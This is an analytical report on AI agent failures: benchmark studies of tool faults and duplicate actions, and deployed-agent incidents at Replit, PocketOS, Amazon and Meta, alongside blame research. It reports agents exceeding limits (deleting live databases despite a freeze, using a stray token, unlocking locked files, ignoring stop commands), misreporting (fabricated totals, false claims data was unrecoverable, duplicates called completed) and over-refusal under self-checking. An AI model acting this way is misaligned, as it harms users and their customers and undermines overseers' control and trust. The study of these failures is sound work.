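*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which agents use chains of simulated tools for jobs such as travel booking and shopping. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. The faulty tool either returns an error message or silently returns wrong data, such as a negative number of items in stock, and the fault either affects only the first call or lasts for the whole task. If a lasting fault leaves no way to complete the task, the agent passes by stopping.

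| Success rate | No fault | Error message, first call only | Error message, lasting | Silent, first call only | Silent, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| The same, warned about faults | – | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| The same, warned about faults | – | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

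The warning was a prompt that mentioned possible tool failures and outlined ways to recover. When an error message appeared once, the warning brought Sonnet's score almost back to its level without faults. But even with the warning, both models succeeded much less often when faults were silent.

Larger models didn't recover much better from tool failures. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate about 18 points higher when tools worked normally, but a recovery rate only 5 points higher. Six models from four developers are weak evidence for a trend, but the results don't suggest that scale alone will fix the problem.

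Kaynar and colleagues looked more closely at what agents do with a faulty reply. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Agents presented wrong or unsupported answers as fact in 38% of runs with partial data, but in only 15% of runs where the computer denied access to a file. After a denial, they usually reported that they couldn't finish.

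Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, to check that the content of the reply made the difference. Agents gave false answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result, and 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. Written reasoning seems to help agents notice faults. Without it, false answers rose from 17% to 26% across all the faults, while correct answers stayed at about 46%.

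They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their figures it does, but fault type accounts for only about 6% of the variation in false answers and the model for about 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else.

### Wrong numbers that look right

Some wrong replies, unlike a negative stock count, contain nothing suspicious. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) introduces AgentOrchBench to study these. In its main tasks, an agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. In disturbed runs the service might, for example, ignore one condition but still return a success code and a plausible count, and repeating the request gives the same wrong number.

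Seven open models answered 85% of undisturbed tasks correctly, but gave a wrong count in 74% of disturbed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 98.6% of undisturbed runs and wrong in 89.4% of disturbed ones.

Extra queries can expose such a fault. Suppose a catalogue lists 120 blood samples, 30 of them from mice. One query counts the samples from mice and another counts those from other species, so the two results should add up to 120. If the service ignores the species condition, both queries return 120, and the total of 240 proves that something is wrong.

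Dip and colleagues compared ways of acting on this check. When the runtime ran the check and only warned the agent, the open models gave wrong counts in 70% of disturbed runs. Also allowing the agent to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18% on average, with rates from 0% to 59% across models. When the runtime withheld the suspect number and accepted only counts that had passed the check, wrong answers fell to 1.7%.

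With this protection, correct answers in disturbed runs also fell, from 16% to 2%, because the agent nearly always gave no count. The check misses any fault that affects all the queries consistently. When Dip and colleagues tested the runtime alone on six new types of fault, it cut wrong answers from 61% to 24.5%.

These results bear on the knowledge condition for blame. Before the check, the agent cannot tell that the count is wrong. After a warning, it has good evidence that the count is wrong, and a person who still reported it would be careless rather than unlucky. In an earlier version of the test, agents reported the suspect count in 64% of the runs in which they got a warning.

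### Actions that succeed although the reply is lost

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. In both, the first payment, to Alex, went through but returned a server error. In one run the agent looked at its past payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven. In the other it started again and paid Alex a second time. The task's scoring program didn't detect the double payment because it checked only that each person had received payments of $200.

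Researchers can test the same error response both when the payment failed and when it went through:

| After the error, the agent | The payment had failed | The payment had gone through |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again | Alex gets $200 | Alex gets $400 |
| Moves on | Alex gets nothing | Alex gets $200 |
| Checks, then decides | Alex gets $200 | Alex gets $200 |

Paying again works only if the first payment failed, and moving on works only if it went through, so an agent that does either without checking can succeed only by luck. Checking the payment record works in both cases, provided that the record is accurate and up to date.

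Li ran this kind of comparison with nine models and 25,930 runs. The six strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions that had succeeded before the reply was lost, because they nearly always checked before trying again. But they duplicated 56% when the original request was still in transit. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, because no error appeared to prompt a check.

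In 123 runs where a request was still on its way, the agent waited at least a minute before sending it again, but every run still ended in a duplicate. Most of these agents waited for the service's stated time for updating its records, but they counted from the error message, when the original request hadn't yet run.

The strongest models duplicated about 30% of unprotected actions when they could look up the result, but only 13% when the service offered no lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator. A lookup can therefore be worse than none if agents trust it too much, although the simulated operator always knew the truth, which makes asking look better than it would be in practice.

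### Checking before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, who classified the four tool faults in the refund example, also tested a remedy. They put a wrapper between the agent and its tools. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists:

- If it does, the wrapper reports success.
- If it doesn't, the wrapper sends the request once more with the same idempotency key.
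- If the evidence is unclear, the wrapper doesn't resend. It checks again if it has attempts left, and otherwise reports failure.

They tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. At the three fault levels, the probability of a timeout was 5%, 20% and 35%, of delayed visibility 5%, 15% and 25%, of partial success 3%, 10% and 15%, and of a conflict with other users 2%, 5% and 10%. Each figure below comes from 25 runs.

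| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper clearly reduced duplicates. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction statistically significant in every setting, but their table lists p-values for the customer task of 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

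The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li's strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, usually checked without any wrapper. The wrapper study therefore measures the benefit of checking over deliberate carelessness, and a deployer may gain less.

The success rates are hard to interpret too. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded at every customer task but duplicated something in 20% of runs. The printed success condition covers only the customer's status and activation time, so a run that sent a customer two welcome messages would pass.

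It is unclear why some duplicates remained even though the wrapper used keys. One possible reason is that it built each key partly from the time of the request, so a late retry could have a different key from the original.

In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for blind retrying, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

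The study doesn't report the time, tokens or money used, but Li measured how much waiting lengthened runs. When a late request always took effect after 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs exactly right, and the average run lengthened from 2.9 to 3.8 simulated minutes. When the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys on every service and software that attached them automatically, agents got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

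### Training with unreliable tools

Faults can also affect what an agent learns. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips under limits such as a budget. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance from 0% to 10% across versions of the model, then tested every version with working tools.

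Injecting errors at rates up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and success on the test dropped clearly. Wu and colleagues show the drop in a chart but don't give a number for it. Without injected errors, the same training method produced a success rate of 48%.

Errors accumulate over a long task. The model first learned from example runs that averaged about nine tool calls. Over nine calls, the chance of at least one error is 37% at a 5% error rate and 61% at a 10% rate. Wu and colleagues think frequent errors left the model with too few successful plans to learn from. The reward in this kind of training depends on the finished plan, so a good decision can receive as little reward as a bad one if a tool failure spoils the plan.

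The test contained no faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice with faults makes an agent better at handling them. The experiment also used only one size of model, and the practice faults all came with a clear error message.

### What recovery shows about guidance

Making a tool fail can show whether an agent is guiding its actions, which is hard to tell when nothing goes wrong. Similarly, a dog in the road would show whether a driver is awake or asleep.

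In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of undisturbed tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 70%. When one call returned an error message, DeepSeek still completed 68% but Sonnet only 49%, a difference that an average over mostly undisturbed tasks would hide. With the warning about faults, Sonnet led again, 75.5% to 71%. Frankfurt's driver must be both able and prepared to intervene. Sonnet was able to correct the error all along, but without prompting it often wasn't prepared to.

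A success rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that reports missing data from one that makes up a total. Both fail the task, but the first keeps some control, because it hasn't passed on a false result and someone else can still act.

But not every recovery is good guidance. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents met files they had no permission to read. When the researchers let agents change the permissions, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 10% to 82%. The researchers had introduced the locks as faults, so unlocking the files counted as a repair. In an office, someone may have locked a file for a reason, and an agent that unlocks it overrides that person's decision.

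### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Some tools return incomplete or wrong results without reporting an error. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research services, for example with a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven returned an ordinary success code with an incomplete or wrong result for at least one of these requests, and one count was 691 times too large.

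This shows that real services fail silently when a request contains a mistake, but not how often agents make such mistakes. On nine of these services, agents with correct documentation and no protection got 92% of counts right. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the agents gave wrong counts 90% of the time.

Faults with the same name can have different effects, depending on their details. Rabanser and colleagues also injected timeouts, but theirs seem to have occurred only when the action had not taken effect, so blind retrying was safe. In *UndoBench* (2026), the reply disappeared after the action had taken effect, and blind retrying duplicated the action in 60% of trials on one payment task and 35% on another. It caused no duplicates in a database task with the same fault, because the database rejected the second copy.

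Injected faults are also much more common than most real ones. Few businesses would keep a payment tool that timed out 35% of the time. A high fault rate is reasonable in an experiment, which needs enough faults to measure recovery, but it makes the overall failure rates poor forecasts. A deployer can use the formula above to combine the recovery rate from a realistic test with the fault rate from its own records.

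Good records of natural faults are scarce. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) counts harmful recoveries in recorded runs instead of injecting faults. It cites an earlier review of 95 failed multi-agent runs. None of those runs had changed a shared or outside system, so they can't show how often agents duplicate payments.

These experiments all concern software, so their figures shouldn't be applied to robots. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on a robot by weakening a motor, moving an object or blurring a camera, then comparing success over repeated trials. But the remedies would differ. A robot's camera can often show whether it has put a cup on the table, which makes checking easier than with a remote payment. However, a robot has no equivalent of an idempotency key, because a second push moves the cup again, and retrying can't repair a cup it has broken.

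### Who should add the checks

Who can prevent a duplicate depends on the fault. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, Li found that the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that his analysis could explain. When a check couldn't reveal this, the model accounted for 8% and the design of the service for 81%. When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. So the tool's provider has the best remedy for late and repeated requests.

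The developer of the runtime can do harm without changing the model. In Li's tests, software that automatically resent failed requests cut the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Users also had some influence, because leaving out the sentence that asked for everything to happen exactly once made weaker models duplicate more actions, though it didn't affect the strongest.

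A deployer achieves little by only telling the agent to be careful. When Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction never to make up data, false answers fell from 17% to 14% overall, with no improvement when the data was incomplete. Supervision by a second model, combined with automatic checks of the agent's answers, cut false answers to 11%. But this took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, and it helped little with incomplete data, because a total based on half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

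Asking the agent to do the checking itself can also backfire. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check, wrong answers in disturbed runs fell to 4.5%, but correct answers in undisturbed runs fell from 92% to 20%. The models seem to have mostly refused to answer. Running the same check in the runtime avoided this problem.

Even when the check is in the runtime, someone has to define what counts as a finished job. For the marketplace, the definition has to require that the customer received exactly one refund, or the check will pass a double payment. Someone must also decide what happens when the check is inconclusive, and the marketplace is better placed to weigh the consequences than the model or the payment service.

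## What incidents with deployed systems show

Failures of deployed systems harm people, so reports of them show whom people blamed, which safeguards companies added afterwards and sometimes who paid. Experiments with broken tools don't show this, because the researchers reset the software and nobody loses money or has to answer for a loss.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and left the programming to the agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and according to SaaStr he had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

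The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in Replit's software stopped the agent from changing the database. The app used the same database for development and live data. Lemkin accepted some of the fault because he had never imagined the two shared a database. A separate development database would have protected the live records whatever the agent did.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it himself. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) calls the agent's statement a lie. SaaStr's account also uses the word, in quotation marks, but suggests that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups and may simply have been guessing. The Stack, a trade publication, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Lemkin could therefore have checked the claim, and he told Fortune (2025)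 that he would now challenge it.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it described the deletion as "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked over empty query results. Empty results are ambiguous, and ambiguous replies of this kind led agents to give false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments. But the agent's explanation is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action regardless of what caused it.

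Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He didn't blame the agent or its user. NDTV reports that he apologised and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. That weekend, Replit started separating development databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Such a quick fix suggests that the precaution would have been easy to take earlier, which strengthens the case for blaming Replit. The incident alarmed Lemkin and took up his time, but he didn't lose his data in the end.

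### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of its system. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder's account of the incident, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and sent one command. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database.

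Two safeguards were missing. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a command sent directly to Railway's software took effect immediately. The token, which PocketOS had created only to manage web addresses, gave access to everything in the company's account. Crane says every Railway token gave this much access. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

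The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work and Railway for allowing instant deletion. He put off the question of the model's responsibility and said he had contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab blamed the agent's loose interpretation of its task but also described Railway's missing protections, which Tom's Hardware read as an apparent admission of some culpability. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation. The rental firms had already done the emergency work, though they had no part in any of these decisions.

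Crane says little about PocketOS's share of the responsibility. The company kept the token where the agent could find it, and its latest usable backup was three months old. Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, warned that wiping a volume also deleted the backups stored there. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and Cursor could have blocked the command until a person approved it. Any one of these measures would have prevented most of the harm, whatever the other companies did. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility. It is the opposite of a responsibility gap, although each company can still blame the others.

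### Working tools and missing permission

In both cases, the tools did what the agent asked. Railway's software deleted the volume the agent specified, so in Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' terms the problem wasn't a false or missing reply. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. If that is true, it was mistaken about what the command would do, and a more reliable tool would have carried out the same command.

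The agents also lacked permission. Lemkin had forbidden changes, and nobody had asked Cursor's agent to delete anything. This problem can arise even when no data is lost. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the issue was authorisation rather than a failing tool. The company testified about the incident in October.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had given the car its route, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

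The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The system detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms. Its warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

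Several other safeguards were missing. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Some months earlier, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. It could review recordings of its safety drivers but rarely did.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely needs intervention. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

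Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash for an undisclosed sum. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Moral crumple zones

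The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position Vasquez was in, that of a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had only limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

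The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez probably had some control over the outcome. But Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked how drivers behaved. It couldn't control when a particular driver would look away, but it had a great deal of control over how often drivers looked away and what happened when they did. The NTSB's findings include both Uber's failures and Vasquez's, while the criminal case included only hers.

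Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers had assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Citing a technology blog, Medsker and Virmani report that Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon had a rule that two people must approve such changes, but hadn't extended it to the agent. According to Huang's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026), the company had set engineers a target for using its AI coding tool only weeks before the outage.

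Medsker and Virmani go too far in saying that the engineer "absorbed liability" for a failure nobody could have prevented. They describe no penalty for the engineer, and Amazon could have prevented the outage by giving the agent fewer permissions or requiring a second approval. Their case for a moral crumple zone is stronger if they mean only that nobody could have intervened once the agent had started.

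| Incident | Who could have stopped it at the time | Who could have prevented it beforehand | Who took most of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably nobody | Replit | Replit |
| PocketOS | Nobody, in nine seconds | PocketOS, Cursor or Railway | Cursor and Railway |
| Amazon's Kiro | Nobody, according to Medsker and Virmani | Amazon | An engineer, according to Medsker and Virmani |
| Tempe | Vasquez | Uber | Vasquez, in the criminal case |

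The person closest to the system doesn't always take the blame. Lemkin and Crane were the closest in their cases, but they were also paying customers who told the story first and to a large audience. Vasquez and the Amazon engineer worked for the companies that ran the systems. Four cases are too few to establish what determined who was blamed, but they suggest that a person's ability to tell their side publicly matters as well as how close they were to the system.

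Attention can also shift to the machine. A Live Science headline quotes the PocketOS agent's "confession", *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Readers who take it at face value may blame the agent and overlook the token and the missing undo. For this reason, Medsker and Virmani object to incident reports that attribute harm to a system's "autonomous behavior", and ask that such reports specify the human decisions behind the system's permissions.

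### How people supervise agents in practice

Companies often respond to worries about AI agents by promising human oversight. Medsker and Virmani argue that real oversight needs three things: enough information to judge a proposed action, enough time to judge it, and a power to refuse that the software enforces. Vasquez had 5.6 seconds in which she might have seen Herzberg, but only 0.2 seconds after the car's warning. Lemkin had plenty of time to set rules, but the software didn't enforce his code freeze.

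Huang describes another failure of this kind. A researcher at Meta, whom Huang calls Yue, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. From her phone, she sent several commands to stop, but it carried on until she shut down the program. Unlike Vasquez, she was paying attention and acted quickly, but her instructions failed because they were only more text for the model to read.

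Huang's explanation is that people supervise at the wrong level. A user authorises a task and the software checks each operation, but the harm comes from the operations' combined outcome. Forty-seven approvals may each look sensible and still lead to disaster. This is a weakness of approving one step at a time, but it doesn't explain the PocketOS case, in which a single deletion did the damage. One approval request that clearly named the live database would probably have prevented it.

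Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people usually supervise agents, which cases like these don't show. It uses records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. With practice, people seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

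That approach works for slow mistakes but not for a nine-second deletion, so its effectiveness depends on how many actions people can undo. Anthropic also used its own model to classify tool calls by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and that 0.8%, or 8,000 in every million, were irreversible.

These figures come from a company studying its own products. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, since the user may have changed their mind. The records also can't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have, which is what a deployer most needs to know before relying on human supervision.

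After a failure, it can be hard to establish who was supervising the agent. Huang reports that only 28% of organisations that deploy autonomous AI can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Organisations that can't do this will also struggle to decide who should explain what the agent did.

### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the news, and the entries vary in quality. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes the PocketOS case with some care, marking details as reported rather than confirmed and noting that Railway helped recover the data. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, says the Replit deletion caused permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back.

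Details of an incident can also change as people retell it. Medsker and Virmani write that Replit's agent created more than 4,000 fake user records as it deleted the database, and Huang writes that it did so to hide the damage. SaaStr's own account doesn't mention these records.

Early reports may be wrong about whether AI was involved. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted workplace software worldwide, and a day later a communications failure stopped flight departures across the United States. Some people suspected AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, preliminary findings traced Microsoft's outage to a software defect the company had introduced in July, and aviation officials had so far found no evidence of an AI-related cause. AI can also cause failures indirectly. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that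 some system failures came from patches for security flaws that AI had uncovered. People who maintain incident databases have to decide whether to count such failures as AI incidents.

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, tried to learn more systematically from these records. The AI Incident Database held 1,449 incidents in April 2026. Researchers had classified 214 of them under a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and 177 of those had usable ratings for both harm and the system's autonomy. Bahidika treats autonomy as low if a person approves each important action, medium if people review the work at intervals, and high if the system pursues a goal without such reviews.

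| Autonomy | Incidents | Incidents with actual tangible harm | Share with such harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 15 | 15% |
| Medium | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| High | 52 | 15 | 29% |

More than half of the incidents involved systems with low autonomy, so the study is about AI failures in general rather than failures of AI agents. The figures also don't show that autonomy makes harm more likely, because journalists may be more interested in harmless mistakes by some kinds of system than by others.

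Bahidika sorted the incidents into four levels of oversight, from actions a system may take alone to actions it should never take alone. The most restrictive level accounted for 23% of incidents. But Bahidika assigned levels partly by how much harm occurred. If the marketplace's agent resent a refund and the seller lost money, the action could fall into the most restrictive level, but the same decision would need only a log entry if the first refund had never gone through. A deployer has to choose the level of oversight before knowing how much harm an action will cause.

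Bahidika then considers whether this oversight would have prevented the 41 incidents with tangible harm. The study places 26 in the forbidden level, with the other 15, which involved low autonomy, triggering only a notification to the user. But under the study's rules, all 41 belong in the forbidden level. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement, and Bahidika acknowledges that this ignores false alarms and attempts to get round the rules.

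The ratings are uncertain too. Bahidika scored agreement between pairs of raters on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores for the level of oversight ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, but one pair scored only 0.44 for autonomy alone. If trained raters disagree about how autonomous a system was, it will be hard to divide responsibility according to autonomy. The study also didn't code whom anyone blamed, so it can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

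### Why incident reports can't give failure rates

Incident reports can be good evidence of how people assigned responsibility, because apologies, refunds and indictments are public events. One well-documented case is enough to show that prosecutors may charge a self-driving car's safety driver and not the company that designed the job, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how often self-driving cars crash.

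A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people used the system. Incident reports usually leave out the second number and contain only part of the first:

expected number of reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that somebody reports

Suppose one marketplace processes 10,000 refunds with the agent that retries blindly, and another processes a million with the agent that checks the ledger. The first agent makes about 400 double payments and the second about 4,000. If one double payment in 400 reaches a database, the database will have one report about the first agent and ten about the second. Judged by the number of reports, the second agent looks ten times worse, although its rate of double payments is ten times lower.

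The share of failures that people report also varies. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on social media, but many companies would rather keep quiet. Sometimes even the people responsible for a failure do not know about it. In Li's tests, agents usually described duplicated actions as completed tasks, so a company that relied on reports like these would not know it had a failure to submit to a database.

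A single accident is weak evidence about how often a system has accidents, even when the amount of use is roughly known. Suppose Uber's test cars had driven three million miles by the time of the Tempe crash. One death in that distance is compatible with a true rate from just under one to about 186 deaths per 100 million miles (a 95% interval). The rate for ordinary American driving, a little over one, is just inside that range. The crash is much better evidence about Uber's safeguards, because the NTSB could examine those directly.

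Aviation can set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours because airlines record the hours as well as the accidents. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that companies using AI agents build a similar culture of reporting incidents. To calculate a failure rate from the reports, the companies would also have to publish how many actions their agents took and check the results of those actions against evidence other than the agents' own accounts.

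## How people assign blame when an automated system fails

Who gets blamed for a real accident depends on many things at once, including who tells the story first. Researchers can separate these influences by giving people short written cases, called vignettes, that differ in one detail. Participants then rate how intentionally someone acted, how much they caused the harm or how much blame they deserve.

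### Luck and the seriousness of the result

According to Mele and Moser's analysis of intentional action, nobody intentionally rolls a six with a fair die, because skill makes no difference. In *Skill, luck, control, and intentional action* (2007), Nadelhoffer tested whether ordinary people agree. In his "immoral die" case, Brown needs a six and rolls one, and participants judged that he did so intentionally. Nadelhoffer concludes that people don't require skill or control to call an act intentional, because the act's moral features can outweigh those considerations. Mele conceded that such a result would suggest that the ordinary concept is less opposed to chance than many philosophers think.

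This supports the suspicion that people judge Gert's lethal device differently from Mike's dice because killing is serious. It is less clear whether seriousness is part of the concept of intentional action or distorts how people apply it. Someone who wants to condemn Brown may agree that Brown acted intentionally because denying it sounds like an excuse.

When nothing bad happens, luck has a large effect on how intentional people judge an action to be. Pavese and colleagues gave about 950 Americans one vignette each and asked them to rate, from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that the person in it had acted intentionally.

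| What the person did | Succeeded by luck | Succeeded without luck |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed the colleague who got a promotion (averaged with two other cases) | −10 | 43 |
| Lost a lottery | 2 | 44 |
| Led lost travellers to water | −11 | 28 |
| Sent a radio signal at exactly 4pm | 14 | 44 |

In the lottery case, Alvin hates cruises and wants to avoid winning one, so he picks one number out of a million and hopes to lose. In one version the draw is fair. In the other, he knows which number the company has fixed as the winner and picks a different one. He is almost certain to lose either way, so his success rate can't explain the 42-point difference between the versions. Pavese and colleagues think knowledge explains it, because Alvin knows that he will lose only in the rigged lottery. But the rigged lottery also gives him control, since he could have won by picking the fixed number. The case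 therefore fits equally well with the idea that control requires being able to change the odds.

The radio case is better evidence for their view. In the lucky version, Silvia, a spy, relies on a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Participants agreed about equally in both versions that she knew how to send the signal on time, but their ratings of intention were 30 points lower in the lucky version. The wording may have contributed, because the lucky version says that she succeeded "by pure luck" and the other gives no such hint.

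### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Most failures of automated systems are unintended, so experiments about them usually measure blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues described imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each was to blame from 0 to 100. For a machine driver, they rated the car or its manufacturer.

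In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants gave the driver who made the mistake about 60 points more blame than the other driver, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference. In other crashes, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more.

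| Study | People in the analysis | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 online workers | 16.9 |
| 2. Short description | 382 online workers | 17.5 |
| 3. The car must hit one person or five | 389 online workers | 3.6 |
| 4. Mock news article | 375 online workers | 10.7 |
| 5. The same mock article | 2,000 people representative of the US | 2.6 |

(The first three studies combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death.)

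The human's presence seems to have lowered the machine's rating. A machine that was the main driver scored 68 when another machine was supposed to monitor it and 57 when a human was, although it did the same thing both times.

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases. The pattern matches the Tempe crash, in which prosecutors charged only the safety driver. But a 2.6-point effect is weak support for a prediction about the public. Studies 4 and 5 used the same design, yet their 95% intervals (about 6 to 15 points and 1 to 4 points) don't overlap, so the size of the effect seems to depend on who takes part. Neither study included a car with two machine drivers, so neither tested whether a human's presence lowers the machine's blame in the wider population.

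Higher expectations of human drivers don't explain why participants blamed the human more. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, and that these ratings didn't account for the difference in blame.

### What people expect of an AI system

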